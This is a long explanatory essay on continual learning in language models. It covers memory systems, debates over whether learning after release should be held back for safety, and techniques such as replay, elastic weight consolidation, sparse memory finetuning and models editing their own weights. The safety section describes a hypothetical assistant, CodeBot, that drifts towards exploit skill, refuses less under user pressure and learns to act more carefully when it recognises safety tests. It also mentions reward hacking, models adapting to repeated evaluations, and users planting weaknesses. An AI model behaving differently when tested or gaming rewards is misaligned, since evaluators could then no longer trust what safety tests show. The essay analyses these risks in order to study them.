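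With sparse attention, each new token attends to only some of the earlier ones. If the model selects 2,000 tokens out of 12.5 million, it avoids nearly all the work of reading the cache, but it still has to store everything in case it is relevant to a later token. In a stricter version, 60 of the 80 layers keep only the most recent 4,000 tokens or so. Total storage again falls to about 1 terabyte, but those layers can no longer attend directly to anything older. Selecting tokens by relevance can also miss a remark from March that matters only in combination with one from June, because a quick relevance score may be low for each remark separately.

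Summaries save the most space. A summary one hundredth as long as the original leaves 125,000 tokens, or 41 gigabytes, which today's context windows can hold. But whoever writes the summary has to guess what will matter later. Patel complained about a failure of this sort, in which Claude Code undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. Repeated summarizing loses more. If each round keeps 90% of the details that will turn out to matter, 35% remain after ten rounds.

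### How memory products work

Most products avoid these drawbacks by using external memory. Meta advertises Muse Wonder's version as Active Memory. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (Meta, 2026) defines this as the ability to carry what matters to a user across conversations and recall the details relevant to the task. Meta claims it can do this for weeks or months, according to The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model*.

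Meta's announcement describes what the feature does but not how it works. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the September launch of the personal agent that Muse Wonder is to power, says the agent can remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends invitations to a dinner party. A typical memory system would do this as follows.

1. **Writing.** The user mentions in passing that a friend, say Ana, is allergic to nuts. A model picks this out as worth keeping, and the software saves a short note. MinIO's *How memory works*, the manual for a storage product for agents, lists several forms such records can take, including memory files, tags and annotations kept beside the data they describe.
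2. **Indexing.** The software adds something to search by, such as Ana's name, the date or a list of numbers representing the note's meaning. Microsoft's *Memora* keeps this index separate from the content, so that the notes can stay detailed while the index stays small.
3. **Retrieval.** Weeks later the user asks for a menu and a guest list. The software searches the store for notes that match the request and takes the best few.
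4. **Insertion.** It places those notes in the model's input along with the request. The frozen model reads "Ana is allergic to nuts" as though the user had just typed it, and leaves out the walnut cake.
5. **Revision.** After the task, the software may add new notes, merge duplicates or replace those that are out of date.

Users can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, which suggests that Meta stores these details as separate records outside the weights. Users can also opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models. A conversation with Muse can therefore change both what the agent remembers about that user now and, separately, the weights of a later model.

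A note helps only if the search finds it. If a stored note says that Ana is pregnant and the user asks for a sushi menu, the note should change the menu. But it shares few words with the request, so a simple search may miss it. Models can also mention irrelevant notes. Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder* reports that the larger version of the model scored 0.86 out of 1 on Meta's internal tests of recall. If that score were the share of details recalled, and misses were independent, a model that needed five details for a task would recall all of them 47% of the time. Because the tests are internal, outsiders cannot yet say how the model's recall compares with a human assistant's.

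Knowledge that people cannot put into words is harder to store in notes. A note can say that Patel dislikes slow openings, and a few before-and-after edits can illustrate it, but a good editor's judgement covers cases that nobody has described. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* describes the missing piece as a pathway from what a model learns in its context to what it knows in its weights. Van de Ven, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a middle position, as they think learning in context and learning in the weights have complementary strengths that a modular memory should combine. If so, written notes would be one part of a system that also updates its weights.

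### Learning differently from people

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that developers need to reproduce human learning. In his reply to Patel, *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that today's systems already count as artificial general intelligence and that continual learning, as Patel describes it, does not matter for their current path of development. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he predicted that further scaling would yield something "indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the solution will produce a new type of AI, separate from the steady improvement of language-model systems.

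Lambert's prediction is about behaviour, so it would fail only if the difference between improving through weights and improving through notes kept showing up in an assistant's work. An employer who cannot see that difference has little reason to care about it. The claim that the improvement comes "for free" is harder to defend. Scaling may improve a model's use of context without a new learning algorithm, but someone still has to pay for the memory and for the model to reread the record.

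The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied at greater length to Patel's 2025 essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel had argued that large companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, not because the companies were stodgy. Mowshowitz thought the models of the time would have a transformative effect even if they never learned on the job, because firms would gradually rebuild their work around what the models could do. He argued that they wouldn't then need an AI that fit the job description of the person who did the work before.

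Mowshowitz also thought that Patel had given up too early on the available tools. He suggested that when a model learns a user's style halfway through an essay, the user can save that exchange and start the next session with several like it. If summaries lose the reason for a change to a program, a comment in the code can preserve it. Mowshowitz admitted that he did not know whether this worked yet. He found even the saxophone comparison too pessimistic. A teacher with a million tokens of instructions could send in the same student, in exactly the same state, as many times as necessary. The student could also write a program that plays the instrument through a robot. This changes the task, but it is useful because a program is another place to store a skill outside the weights.

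Mowshowitz thinks that few firms have put as much effort into equipping a model for one role, with purpose-built tools and periodic extra training, as employers put into their staff. An American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and many employees in other jobs bring in no profit for years. Mowshowitz's reply shows that firms had much left to try, but not that it would have worked. Periodic training also changes the model's weights, so he is not claiming that notes alone are enough.

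### New releases and lost lessons

Mowshowitz suggests that firms have not made this effort because models improve so quickly that it is rarely worthwhile. He expects that it would soon become worthwhile if progress stalled. The same reasoning applies to learning in the weights. Suppose a deployed copy improves at a steady rate and loses what it has learned whenever its developer replaces the model. On average, it will have been learning for half the time between replacements. OpenAI left 75 days between publishing the documentation for GPT-6 Astra and for GPT-6.2. Replacing models at that interval would leave an average of five or six weeks of learning, compared with six months if there were one release a year. Customers who wait for the next release get a model that is better at most things, without paying to teach it.

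The lessons are lost because a change to the weights is specific to one network. An adapter trained for one model will generally not work on its successor, but the successor can read the old model's notes from the day it is released. Written memory therefore has an advantage as long as releases are frequent.

A developer can get around the reset by keeping records of what happened in use and training the new model on them. The training has to be repeated, but the lessons are kept. Cursor goes further and releases a new checkpoint every few hours, so it learns from users through the releases themselves. The argument is weakest for knowledge specific to one workplace, on which Patel rests much of his case. Frequent releases do not supply that knowledge, so the model would have to get it from the firm's notes.

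### If scaling needs a new paradigm after all

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander responds to people who see no urgency about AI because they expect language models to fall short. He grants for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence needs a new paradigm, but denies that this puts it far off. The essay makes no claim about continual learning, but its argument would apply to it.

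He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years so far will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the chance that the next breakthrough arrives within r years is

r ÷ (t + r)

The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote. Setting t = 9 gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 50% chance within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. Since many people who believe in language models expect them to need three to five years anyway, he concludes that even a sceptic should take the near term seriously. He thinks the wait will probably be shorter, because the field has many more researchers than it did and AI will increasingly help them.

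The result depends heavily on the starting date. If t is how long catastrophic forgetting has been an unsolved problem, 37 years, the same formula gives a 25% chance of a solution within about twelve years. Neither calculation accounts for what researchers have tried or how close they are to a solution.

Alexander also argues, independently of the formula, that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an older method stopped improving with more computation. In his view, laboratories have little reason to risk switching to a replacement while language models keep improving. If improvement stopped, they would spend a few months testing existing proposals and then resume scaling. He points out that much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger systems, which now exist.

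Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first and to speed up research so much that flexible online learning follows within the year. In *AI 2027*, developers start with a cruder method, adding a round of training on new data every week and later every day.

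This argument assumes that one of the existing proposals will work and that developers will notice when they need it. Amodei's remark that Anthropic is already working on continual learning suggests that laboratories explore alternatives before progress stalls, which makes a quick switch more likely. But new models can keep scoring higher on benchmarks made up of separate tasks even if they learn nothing from their work. Developers might then see no stall and have little reason to change a method that fails only on jobs their tests do not measure.

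## The view that learning after release should be held back for safety

If Amodei is right that a frozen model with enough context can do most jobs, developers would lose little by not updating a model's weights after release. He raised that option in a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. Douthat asked how fixed the alignment of millions of AI agents could be, especially once they learned more continuously. Amodei answered that today's agents keep the same weights wherever they work. He said that plenty can go wrong because they face so many situations, but that it is as if the same person were in all of them, which has made alignment easier. Learning on the job would bring "all these new alignment problems". He doubted that AI needed it, and suggested that one way to make AI systems safe might be "not having them do continual learning".

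He hedged nearly every part of this. He said nobody knew yet whether the ability was necessary. He still had "a lot of skepticism" about treaties, though he thought an agreement to take one technical path and avoid another was at least not "dead on arrival". Anthropic could accept such restraint and continue its own work on continual learning if a longer context turns out to be the solution. If the solution requires changing weights, it would have to choose between the two.

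Milder versions of the position would let a model's weights change within set limits, or would require each change to pass a check before it took effect. They rely on the same argument about what safety tests can show.

### What a test result covers

The argument has three steps:

1. A safety test describes the weights that the testers ran.
2. Learning after deployment changes those weights.
3. The result therefore supports a claim about the later model only if something limits how far its behaviour can have moved, or if someone tests it again.

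The two-weight model shows how quickly a safety test result can become invalid. Suppose a safety rule says that the model's output on task A, where the input is (1, 1), must never exceed 3. The original weights (1, 1) give 2, so the model passes. After release, it learns task B. One step raises w1 to 2 and the output on A to 3, which the rule still allows. A second step raises w1 to 2.5 and the output to 3.5, which breaks the rule. Nobody attacked the model, and its answers on B improved throughout. The operator could have kept the test result valid by stopping w1 at 2, but that would also have limited what the model could learn. Its answer on B would have stayed at 2, when the right answer is 3.

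The effect of changing a model's weights is easy to calculate when there are two of them but hard to predict when there are billions. In a large model, a small change may remove one important refusal and leave almost everything else as it was. In a January 2026 essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists limits on drift among the tools that do not yet exist in mature form.

The essay describes how an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, could change over six months of use without malice on anyone's part. At release it refuses to write malware and has little skill at exploiting software flaws. It gets better at exploiting them as security researchers discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons. Other users object when it refuses their requests, most of which turn out to be legitimate, and because it learns from user satisfaction, it refuses less often. CodeBot may also come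 to recognise the formal style of safety tests and behave more carefully during them.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and its author thought continual learning in frontier models was still some way off. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests that it may be closer than most people assume. The mechanism is plausible whichever view of the timing is right, because a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills, and researchers have found that further training on harmless data can weaken those refusals.

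The AI researchers Yejin Choi and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about learning after release at Davos in January 2026. Choi said that beginners in machine learning are taught to keep training and testing apart, and that mixing them is "almost a sin". She wants to break that rule, arguing that a baby has to learn in real life from its first day. Bengio replied that after enough learning of this kind, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". The publication *Transformer* credited that warning to Choi, but the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to Bengio.

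Choi hoped that a model trained from the start to understand human norms would build all its later learning on them. Bengio asked about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. Such a model might understand human values well and still pursue something slightly different. Choi answered that people balance many goals instead of maximising one reward, and that AI should do the same. Her answer describes the model she wants, but a safety tester couldn't use it to check whether a particular model has stayed that way.

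The other way to satisfy the third step is to test the model again. But Stephanie Chan points out in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, as is the reinforcement learning that developers use for alignment. How serious this is depends on how many models there are, how often they change and by how much. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 500 × 1,440 = 720,000 new sets of weights a day. Chan also warns that a model may adapt to tests that are repeated. An operator can prevent this for formal tests by running them on a copy and then deleting it, but that doesn't reduce the cost.

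Chan also sees reason for optimism because part of the danger is ordinary forgetting. If researchers solved continual learning in the right way, a model might keep its safety training as reliably as its other skills. That would help keep new lessons from overwriting refusals, but it would not stop CodeBot from learning to exploit software, because CodeBot can learn that without forgetting anything.

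### Companies that learn from their users

Nathan Lambert worries about who controls the learning. In a passage quoted by Transformer, he fears a "rapid and personalized feedback loop" running back to an AI system that a company owns. He would be happy to have continual learning if companies' incentives were better, but as things stand he would rather they did not offer it to the general public at all. Transformer compares such a system to social media algorithms, which adjust what people see to their interests in real time. Better safety tests would not resolve this concern, because a model could pass every test for dangerous knowledge and still learn what kind of flattery keeps each user coming back.

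Patel's business forecasts make the concern more concrete. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he expects that dropping a model that has learned from a customer for months will be like dismissing an experienced employee, so its provider will be able to charge more. He also thinks providers may subsidise customers who let the model train on their work, and deny their best models to those who refuse. Customers would then find it hardest to leave the models that had learned the most from them.

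But a ban on weight updates would leave most of Lambert's worry in place, because the loop he fears does not require changing weights. A company can record what keeps each user engaged and put that record into a frozen model's input. Lambert wrote in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that language-model systems will learn continually, though not as people do, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had already become far better for him.

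### Safety through correction in use

Others argue that AI will become safe mainly through use. Patel made this case in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, his interview with Sutskever, when they discussed whether to build superintelligence directly, without releasing weaker systems first. Aircraft crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. He thought this was mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different.

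His examples support releasing a system and learning from its failures, but in both, people do the learning. After a crash, engineers study the wreckage and change the design or the procedures. Linux developers review a correction before they include it in a release. Engineers also check systems before use. At a workshop described in FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton said that aviation, nuclear and automotive engineers certify a system on several dimensions at once, and that this is much of what makes those systems safe. He proposed consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety as the dimensions for AI agents.

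AI developers already learn from use between one frozen version and the next. A rule could allow this and forbid only changes that reach users before anyone has checked them. Cursor's Composer would be allowed despite its five-hour training rounds, because Cursor tests each checkpoint before release. How well such a rule worked would depend heavily on how good the tests were.

If a model is frozen at release, a flaw in it may last until the next version, unless the developer can block it with a filter or an instruction. A model that learned from every session might lose the flaw the same day, but it could acquire a new one just as fast. If updates from all sessions were pooled, the new flaw could reach every user before anyone reported it.

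Patel accepts much of the argument about tests. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he wrote that almost all current alignment techniques are meant for frozen weights, and that he knew of little research on how to stop a constantly changing model from becoming deceptive. He also worries that users could plant weaknesses, much as Goedecke described, in a model that pools what it learns from all its users. He still thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year. If governments want to evaluate models, he suggests they inspect them every month or quarter instead of once before release. According to Lawfare, regulating models that learn will also probably involve different trade-offs from regulating static ones. But at Composer's pace, about 440 versions could go live between two quarterly inspections, so outside inspectors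 would see very few of them.

Sutskever came to favour gradual release for another reason. He told Patel that powerful AI is hard to imagine, even for most people who work on it, so developers have to show it to the world. He expects companies to become much more cautious, and governments and the public to want action, once AI feels powerful. A series of frozen models, each more capable than the last, could do this. But Sutskever also wants his eager superintelligent student to learn its job after deployment, and a ban on learning in the weights might rule that out. He said it would be nice to have some kind of agreement to restrain extremely powerful AI, but he did not propose restricting how it learns.

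### Could anyone enforce the line?

A treaty against learning in the weights would need a way to detect it, and conversations with the system may not be enough. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a finite set of behavioural tests cannot cleanly separate learning from adaptation, and the distinction also depends on which changing parts one includes in the description of the agent.

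Two versions of the two-weight model show why. One keeps its original weights (1, 1) and has a note that changes task B's input from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The other has no notes but has learned the weights (3, −1). Both output 2 on task A and 3 on task B. An outsider who tried another input, such as (0, 1), would get 1 from the first and −1 from the second, and so learn that the versions differ. But without seeing the notes or the weights, the outsider still could not tell which version has the note and which has the new weights.

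An inspector could more easily tell whether a model's weights had changed if the developer cooperated. The inspector could have the model's notes deleted and start a new session. If the improvement survived, it would probably be in the weights. The inspector could also compute a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if even one weight did, and compare it with another taken a month later. It would be harder to prove that the hashed weights were the ones being used to serve users, because that would require access to the developer's servers, which a rival company or country might not grant.

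The treaty would also have to define what counts as the model's weights. In Google's Titans design, as Transformer describes it, a large core model stays frozen while a small memory network beside it updates its own weights during use. Negotiators could disagree about whether the memory network is separate storage for notes or part of a model that learns.

Developers who accepted a ban on weight updates after release could move much of the learning into the model's context. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tested whether frontier systems improve with experience on tasks from six real-world domains. Plain in-context learning did better than dedicated mechanisms for continual learning, so a developer could comply with the ban and still use the method that did best. Those mechanisms commonly use memory, however, so the result doesn't settle whether notes are better than weight updates. The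 paper also reports that reliable adaptation remains an open problem.

The argument about tests would then apply to the notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats agents with external memory as possible continual learners, provided that what they learn from experience lasts, can be revised and carries over to new situations. After six months, an agent that met this standard would behave differently from how it did when testers examined it with an empty memory. Chan already counts in-context learning as a weak form of continual learning, with side effects that can appear only after deployment.

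Moving the learning into notes would still make systems somewhat safer. Because notes are part of the input, testers can give the frozen model false or hostile ones before release, though they cannot try every combination. After an accident, investigators could put the saved notes back into the same model and try to reproduce the failure. If the weights kept changing, they would need the exact checkpoint in use at the time, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it would be harder to tell whether the original training or later learning caused the failure. These benefits would shrink if developers responded by storing experience as lists of numbers that only the model can interpret, because people could no longer read what the system had learned, even though the weights stayed fixed.

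Researchers are unlikely to hold back on their own. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that his field just keeps pushing what it can do and that politicians may have to deal with the consequences. Companies would also have a commercial reason to go ahead. Patel observes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it publicly. If models learned mainly from deployment, he argues, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning while competitors gained experience. A treaty could remove this pressure only if each side trusted the others to comply. Such trust would be easiest if Amodei is right that AI can do without learning in the weights. If Patel is right that AI needs such learning to master a whole job, whoever secretly broke the agreement would have the only AI that could master one.

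## Updating a trained model without erasing what it knows

A developer would gain from secretly breaking an agreement against learning in the weights only if such learning worked. A large model would have to absorb one lesson after another and still keep the abilities it had at release. Doing either alone is easy, since a frozen model forgets nothing and ordinary training can teach a model almost any fact if the developer accepts what the model loses. For more than thirty years, researchers have looked for ways to do both, and since 2025 several groups have tried new methods on language models. Their results are encouraging for a single update or a short series of updates.

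### Rehearsing old data

The oldest remedy is replay, which dates from the 1990s. It mixes a sample of earlier training data into each new round, so the gradient reflects errors on old tasks as well as the new one. Training on both tasks together succeeded in the two-weight example for the same reason. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) still describes replay as popular and effective.

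Their objection is that the amount to rehearse grows with experience. Suppose a model learns 1,000 lessons one at a time and repeats every earlier lesson once whenever it learns a new one. It then goes through

1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

lessons, about 500 times as many as it would without rehearsal. A developer could cap the cost by repeating only ten old lessons each time, but by the end any given lesson would come up in about one update in a hundred. Lin and colleagues add that a modern model has been through many rounds of training. The developer must rehearse its general knowledge and also its habit of following instructions, and getting the mixture right is delicate. A company that adapts someone else's open model has a more basic problem, since it usually doesn't have the original training data.

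### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, does without old data once the new training starts. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

(λ/2) · Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_i is its value at the end of the earlier training. F_i, the weight's Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to its outputs on the old task, so it is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change those outputs. The sum Σ runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty for moving a weight away from its old value is therefore larger for weights that matter more to the old task.

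In the two-weight model, task A depends equally on both weights, so each has F = 1. With λ = 1, training on task B now ends at (2, 1). The model outputs 2 on B, where the correct answer is 3, and 3 on A, where the correct answer is 2, so its loss is 0.5 on each. This is better than forgetting A entirely, but the weights (3, −1) would solve both tasks. The method doesn't find them because it penalises changes to each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising one doesn't affect A if the other falls by the same amount. A penalty that covered pairs of weights would account for this, but a model with 27 billion weights would need a table of about 7 × 10²⁰ entries, far too many to store.

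The springs also accumulate. Each new lesson makes further weights important, which leaves less room for the next one.

### Training a small addition

A low-rank adapter holds its extra weights in two thin matrices, B and A (tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another). If W0 is one of the model's own weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W = W0 + BA

If W0 is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W0.

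Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. While the adapter is in place, it can disturb old abilities as much as any other change, because BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. For an input x, the adapter adds B(Ax) to the output. This is guaranteed to be zero only if x has no component along any of the 16 directions stored in A, and training does nothing to ensure this for inputs from old tasks. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Biderman and others, which found that training with adapters causes less forgetting than full training but also less learning.

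A developer can instead train a separate adapter for each task, so that no lesson overwrites another. The system then has to recognise which task it is facing. A job that draws on two lessons needs both adapters at once, and they may interfere with each other. Each adapter also has little capacity, so the method works better for a firm with five well-defined tasks than for an assistant that learns something new every day.

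### Writing to a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues, at Meta and Berkeley, tried to reduce the sharing of weights that causes forgetting. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and 22 layers and replaced part of the middle layer with a memory of a million slots. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, a list of 1,024 numbers that feeds into the layer's output. For each token, each of four heads picks the 32 slots whose keys match best, so a token uses at most 128 of the million slots. In an ordinary layer, it would use every weight.

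This wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers trained all the slots that a new lesson used, the model still forgot a lot, because some of those slots served general purposes such as grammar. They therefore ranked the slots with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = share of the new batch's lookups × ln[(1,000 + 1) ÷ (background batches using the slot + 1)]

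The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. Suppose the new lesson uses two slots equally often, and one appears in 900 of the background batches while the other appears in 4. The logarithm is 0.11 for the first and 5.3 for the second, so the second scores about fifty times as high. The method updates only the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them in the main experiment, and freezes everything else. The idea of protecting what matters to old tasks comes from elastic weight consolidation, but this method does so by choosing which numbers may change at all.

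In the main experiment, the researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, making one update per fact on a batch of paraphrases. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions, using F1, a score of how closely an answer matches the correct one. The score fell by 89% after ordinary finetuning (further training of all the weights on the new data), by 71% with adapters and by 11% with sparse memory, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 1,824 Wikipedia passages, one at a time. All three methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, but sparse memory reduced performance on other tasks the least.

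Part of the gap comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for sparse memory and a more elaborate optimizer, AdamW, for the other methods, because each did best that way. When they tried plain gradient descent with adapters, the NaturalQuestions score in one run fell from about 0.14 to 0.09, or roughly a third. But that run also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the new facts, compared with above 0.7 for sparse memory. Sparse memory still forgot less when all the methods used AdamW, so its advantage seems real, though smaller than the difference between 11% and 71% suggests. The starting score was also only 0.14 out of 1, and a small model with so little knowledge to lose is a weak guide to what would happen to a frontier model.

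The experiments show how compactly a network can store a fact. A typical fact involved 100 to 500 slots, and updating 25 was enough for the model to answer how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin had been banned. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that external memory works best for facts. They want models to learn from mistakes and get better at reasoning and programming, where looking up a stored document helps less, and they leave those tasks and larger models to future work.

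Their model also had its memory slots from the start of pretraining, unlike most existing models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that have already been pretrained. Its sparse updates taught the model trivia quickly with little forgetting, while ordinary finetuning taught it less and badly damaged its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The paper also tests a second way to rank the slots, which preserved more old ability when the new data gave only a weak signal, but the best balance of learning and forgetting depended on the task.

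### Learning from the model's own answers

Forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from. In supervised finetuning, a model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In online reinforcement learning, the model generates answers with its current weights, and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. "Online" means that the answers are generated during training, which may still happen long before release. Online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) explains that, of the many ways to do a new task well, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does.

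A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own words 30% of the time and in a textbook's words 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. Supervised training on the textbook pushes the textbook's wording towards 100%. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer only has to remove the wrong ones, and in the ideal case it leaves the two right wordings in their old ratio of 30 to 1. One can measure how far each new model has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over the new model's answers:

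supervised: ln(1 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.6

reinforcement: ln(1 ÷ 0.31) ≈ 1.2

Both models now always answer correctly, but the first has moved about four times as far. Much of that movement only taught it a way of phrasing things, and the weights that changed may have had other uses. Cursor also uses reinforcement learning, which may help explain how it can retrain all of Composer's weights every few hours without ruining the model.

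Reinforcement learning selects among answers that the model already gives at least occasionally. If the model gives the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, it needs about 10,000 attempts for each reward. It will probably never guess that a particular customer wants invoices split by warehouse. Patel wants models to learn this kind of knowledge, which exists only in one workplace, so somebody has to tell them.

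Self-distillation tries to teach a model something new while keeping the training close to what the model already does. The teacher is the model itself with a worked example in its context, and the student is the same model without the example. The student attempts a task, and at each token the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to the possible next tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student wrote the text, the training stays close to what it would have produced anyway, but it can still add something new because the teacher has seen the example. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) argues for this method, which is one version of the pathway from context to weights that Kanan and colleagues hoped for.

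Both papers have since appeared at leading machine-learning conferences, according to the references in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), an October paper that develops a theory of self-distillation and supervised finetuning. But self-distillation can pass on only what the model can do with the example in its context. If Byrnes is right that a frozen model can't grasp a whole new field from textbooks in its context, the teacher won't either, and the student will learn its misunderstandings. This isn't an obstacle for a customer's invoicing rules, which any current model can follow once it has read them.

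### Models that write their own lessons

In the methods so far, people decide what the training data look like. Adam Zweiger and colleagues built a system called SEAL in which the model writes its own. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure, in principle any piece of code, that a system uses to try to change itself to do better at a task. SEAL allows only a narrow version, in which the model produces training data and settings for the training run, and a fixed procedure then updates its weights.

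SEAL uses trial and error to teach the model to write good self-edits. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a test on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. For each of 11 training puzzles, a Llama model with about a billion weights wrote 15 self-edits. The researchers applied each self-edit to a separate copy of the model and checked whether each of the 165 updated models could solve a further example of its puzzle. They then trained the original model to write more self-edits like the successful ones.

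The trained model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 (72.5%) led to the right answer. Eight of the untrained model's self-edits did, and without any update the model solved none of the puzzles. The researchers had picked puzzles that a model of this size could solve with ideal training settings, so the 72.5% doesn't indicate how well the method would work on ARC as a whole. The result does show that training can make a model much better at teaching itself.

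Each self-edit in the test started from the same weights and was used for one puzzle. The model got better at writing lessons from round to round, but the lessons themselves did not build up in a single network. A system that learned on the job would need to retain its lessons as well as get better at writing them.

### Editing weights without training

In November 2026 two groups tried a more direct method, having a language model read a network's weights and write new values into them without computing gradients. Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published the first result in a blog post on November 2. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, they gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the roughly 800 million weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could write Python code to examine and change the weights, and could run the small model up to 50 times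 on practice problems.

The small model's main problem was getting stuck. Of its first 96 test answers, 85 hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, often because the model was repeating itself. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two of the model's layers were writing into its internal state, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, 0.016% of the total. The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on the easier GSM8K. Its score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%.

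Qwen seems to have known a good deal of mathematics before the small edit that produced its sixfold improvement, rather than learning it from the edit. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck, its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. They concluded that editing can remove an obstacle to abilities a model already has but may not be able to create new ones.

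In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, edit itself without a stronger model. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace in which gradients and optimizers were blocked. It could also run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the better of two versions of the experiment, the software also tested the finished edit on 256 problems that the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw the edit.

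It withdrew in five of the eight sessions reported. Fan and colleagues tested the three submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy (original: 57.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting in 7 layers | 57.8%, within the range of chance |
| 2 | Subtracted one pattern from the last layer's output | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1, by less, in 48 layers | 63.8% |

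Most of the benefit again came from the model finishing more of its answers. The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, compared with 26.1% for the version from session 8. In one case, the original repeated a single sentence 549 times and never gave an answer. Session 8's edit changed how quickly certain layers discard older material, which, according to the model's own explanation, stopped long chains of reasoning from getting stuck. The repair is useful and requires no extra computation each time the model answers, but it is still some way from learning a trade.

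Fan and colleagues write that the model "keeps getting better" and that its accuracy only rises over the eight sessions. Their figure plots the accuracy of the model's most recently submitted edit. But every session began with the original weights, so later sessions did not build on earlier ones. Three unequal results in random order will be ascending one time in six. The sequence therefore looks like three separate attempts, the last of which happened to be the best. To show that improvements accumulate, the researchers would have to start each session from the previous session's weights, which they list among their plans for future work.

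Their held-out problems came from the same pool of mathematics questions as the practice problems, so the gains don't show how the edits affected the model's other skills. Another of their experiments suggests why this matters. They filled eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, which left the copy unable to solve any problems. They then asked the original model to repair it. The model found the damaged matrix and limited the size of its extreme values, but it wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread and did the same to 19 undamaged matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of a set of new problems. When the researchers kept only the change to the damaged matrix, it solved 55.0%, close to the undamaged model's 58.5%. The unnecessary edits had lowered the score by 22 points, and nothing in the session alerted the model to this.

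### From one update to thousands

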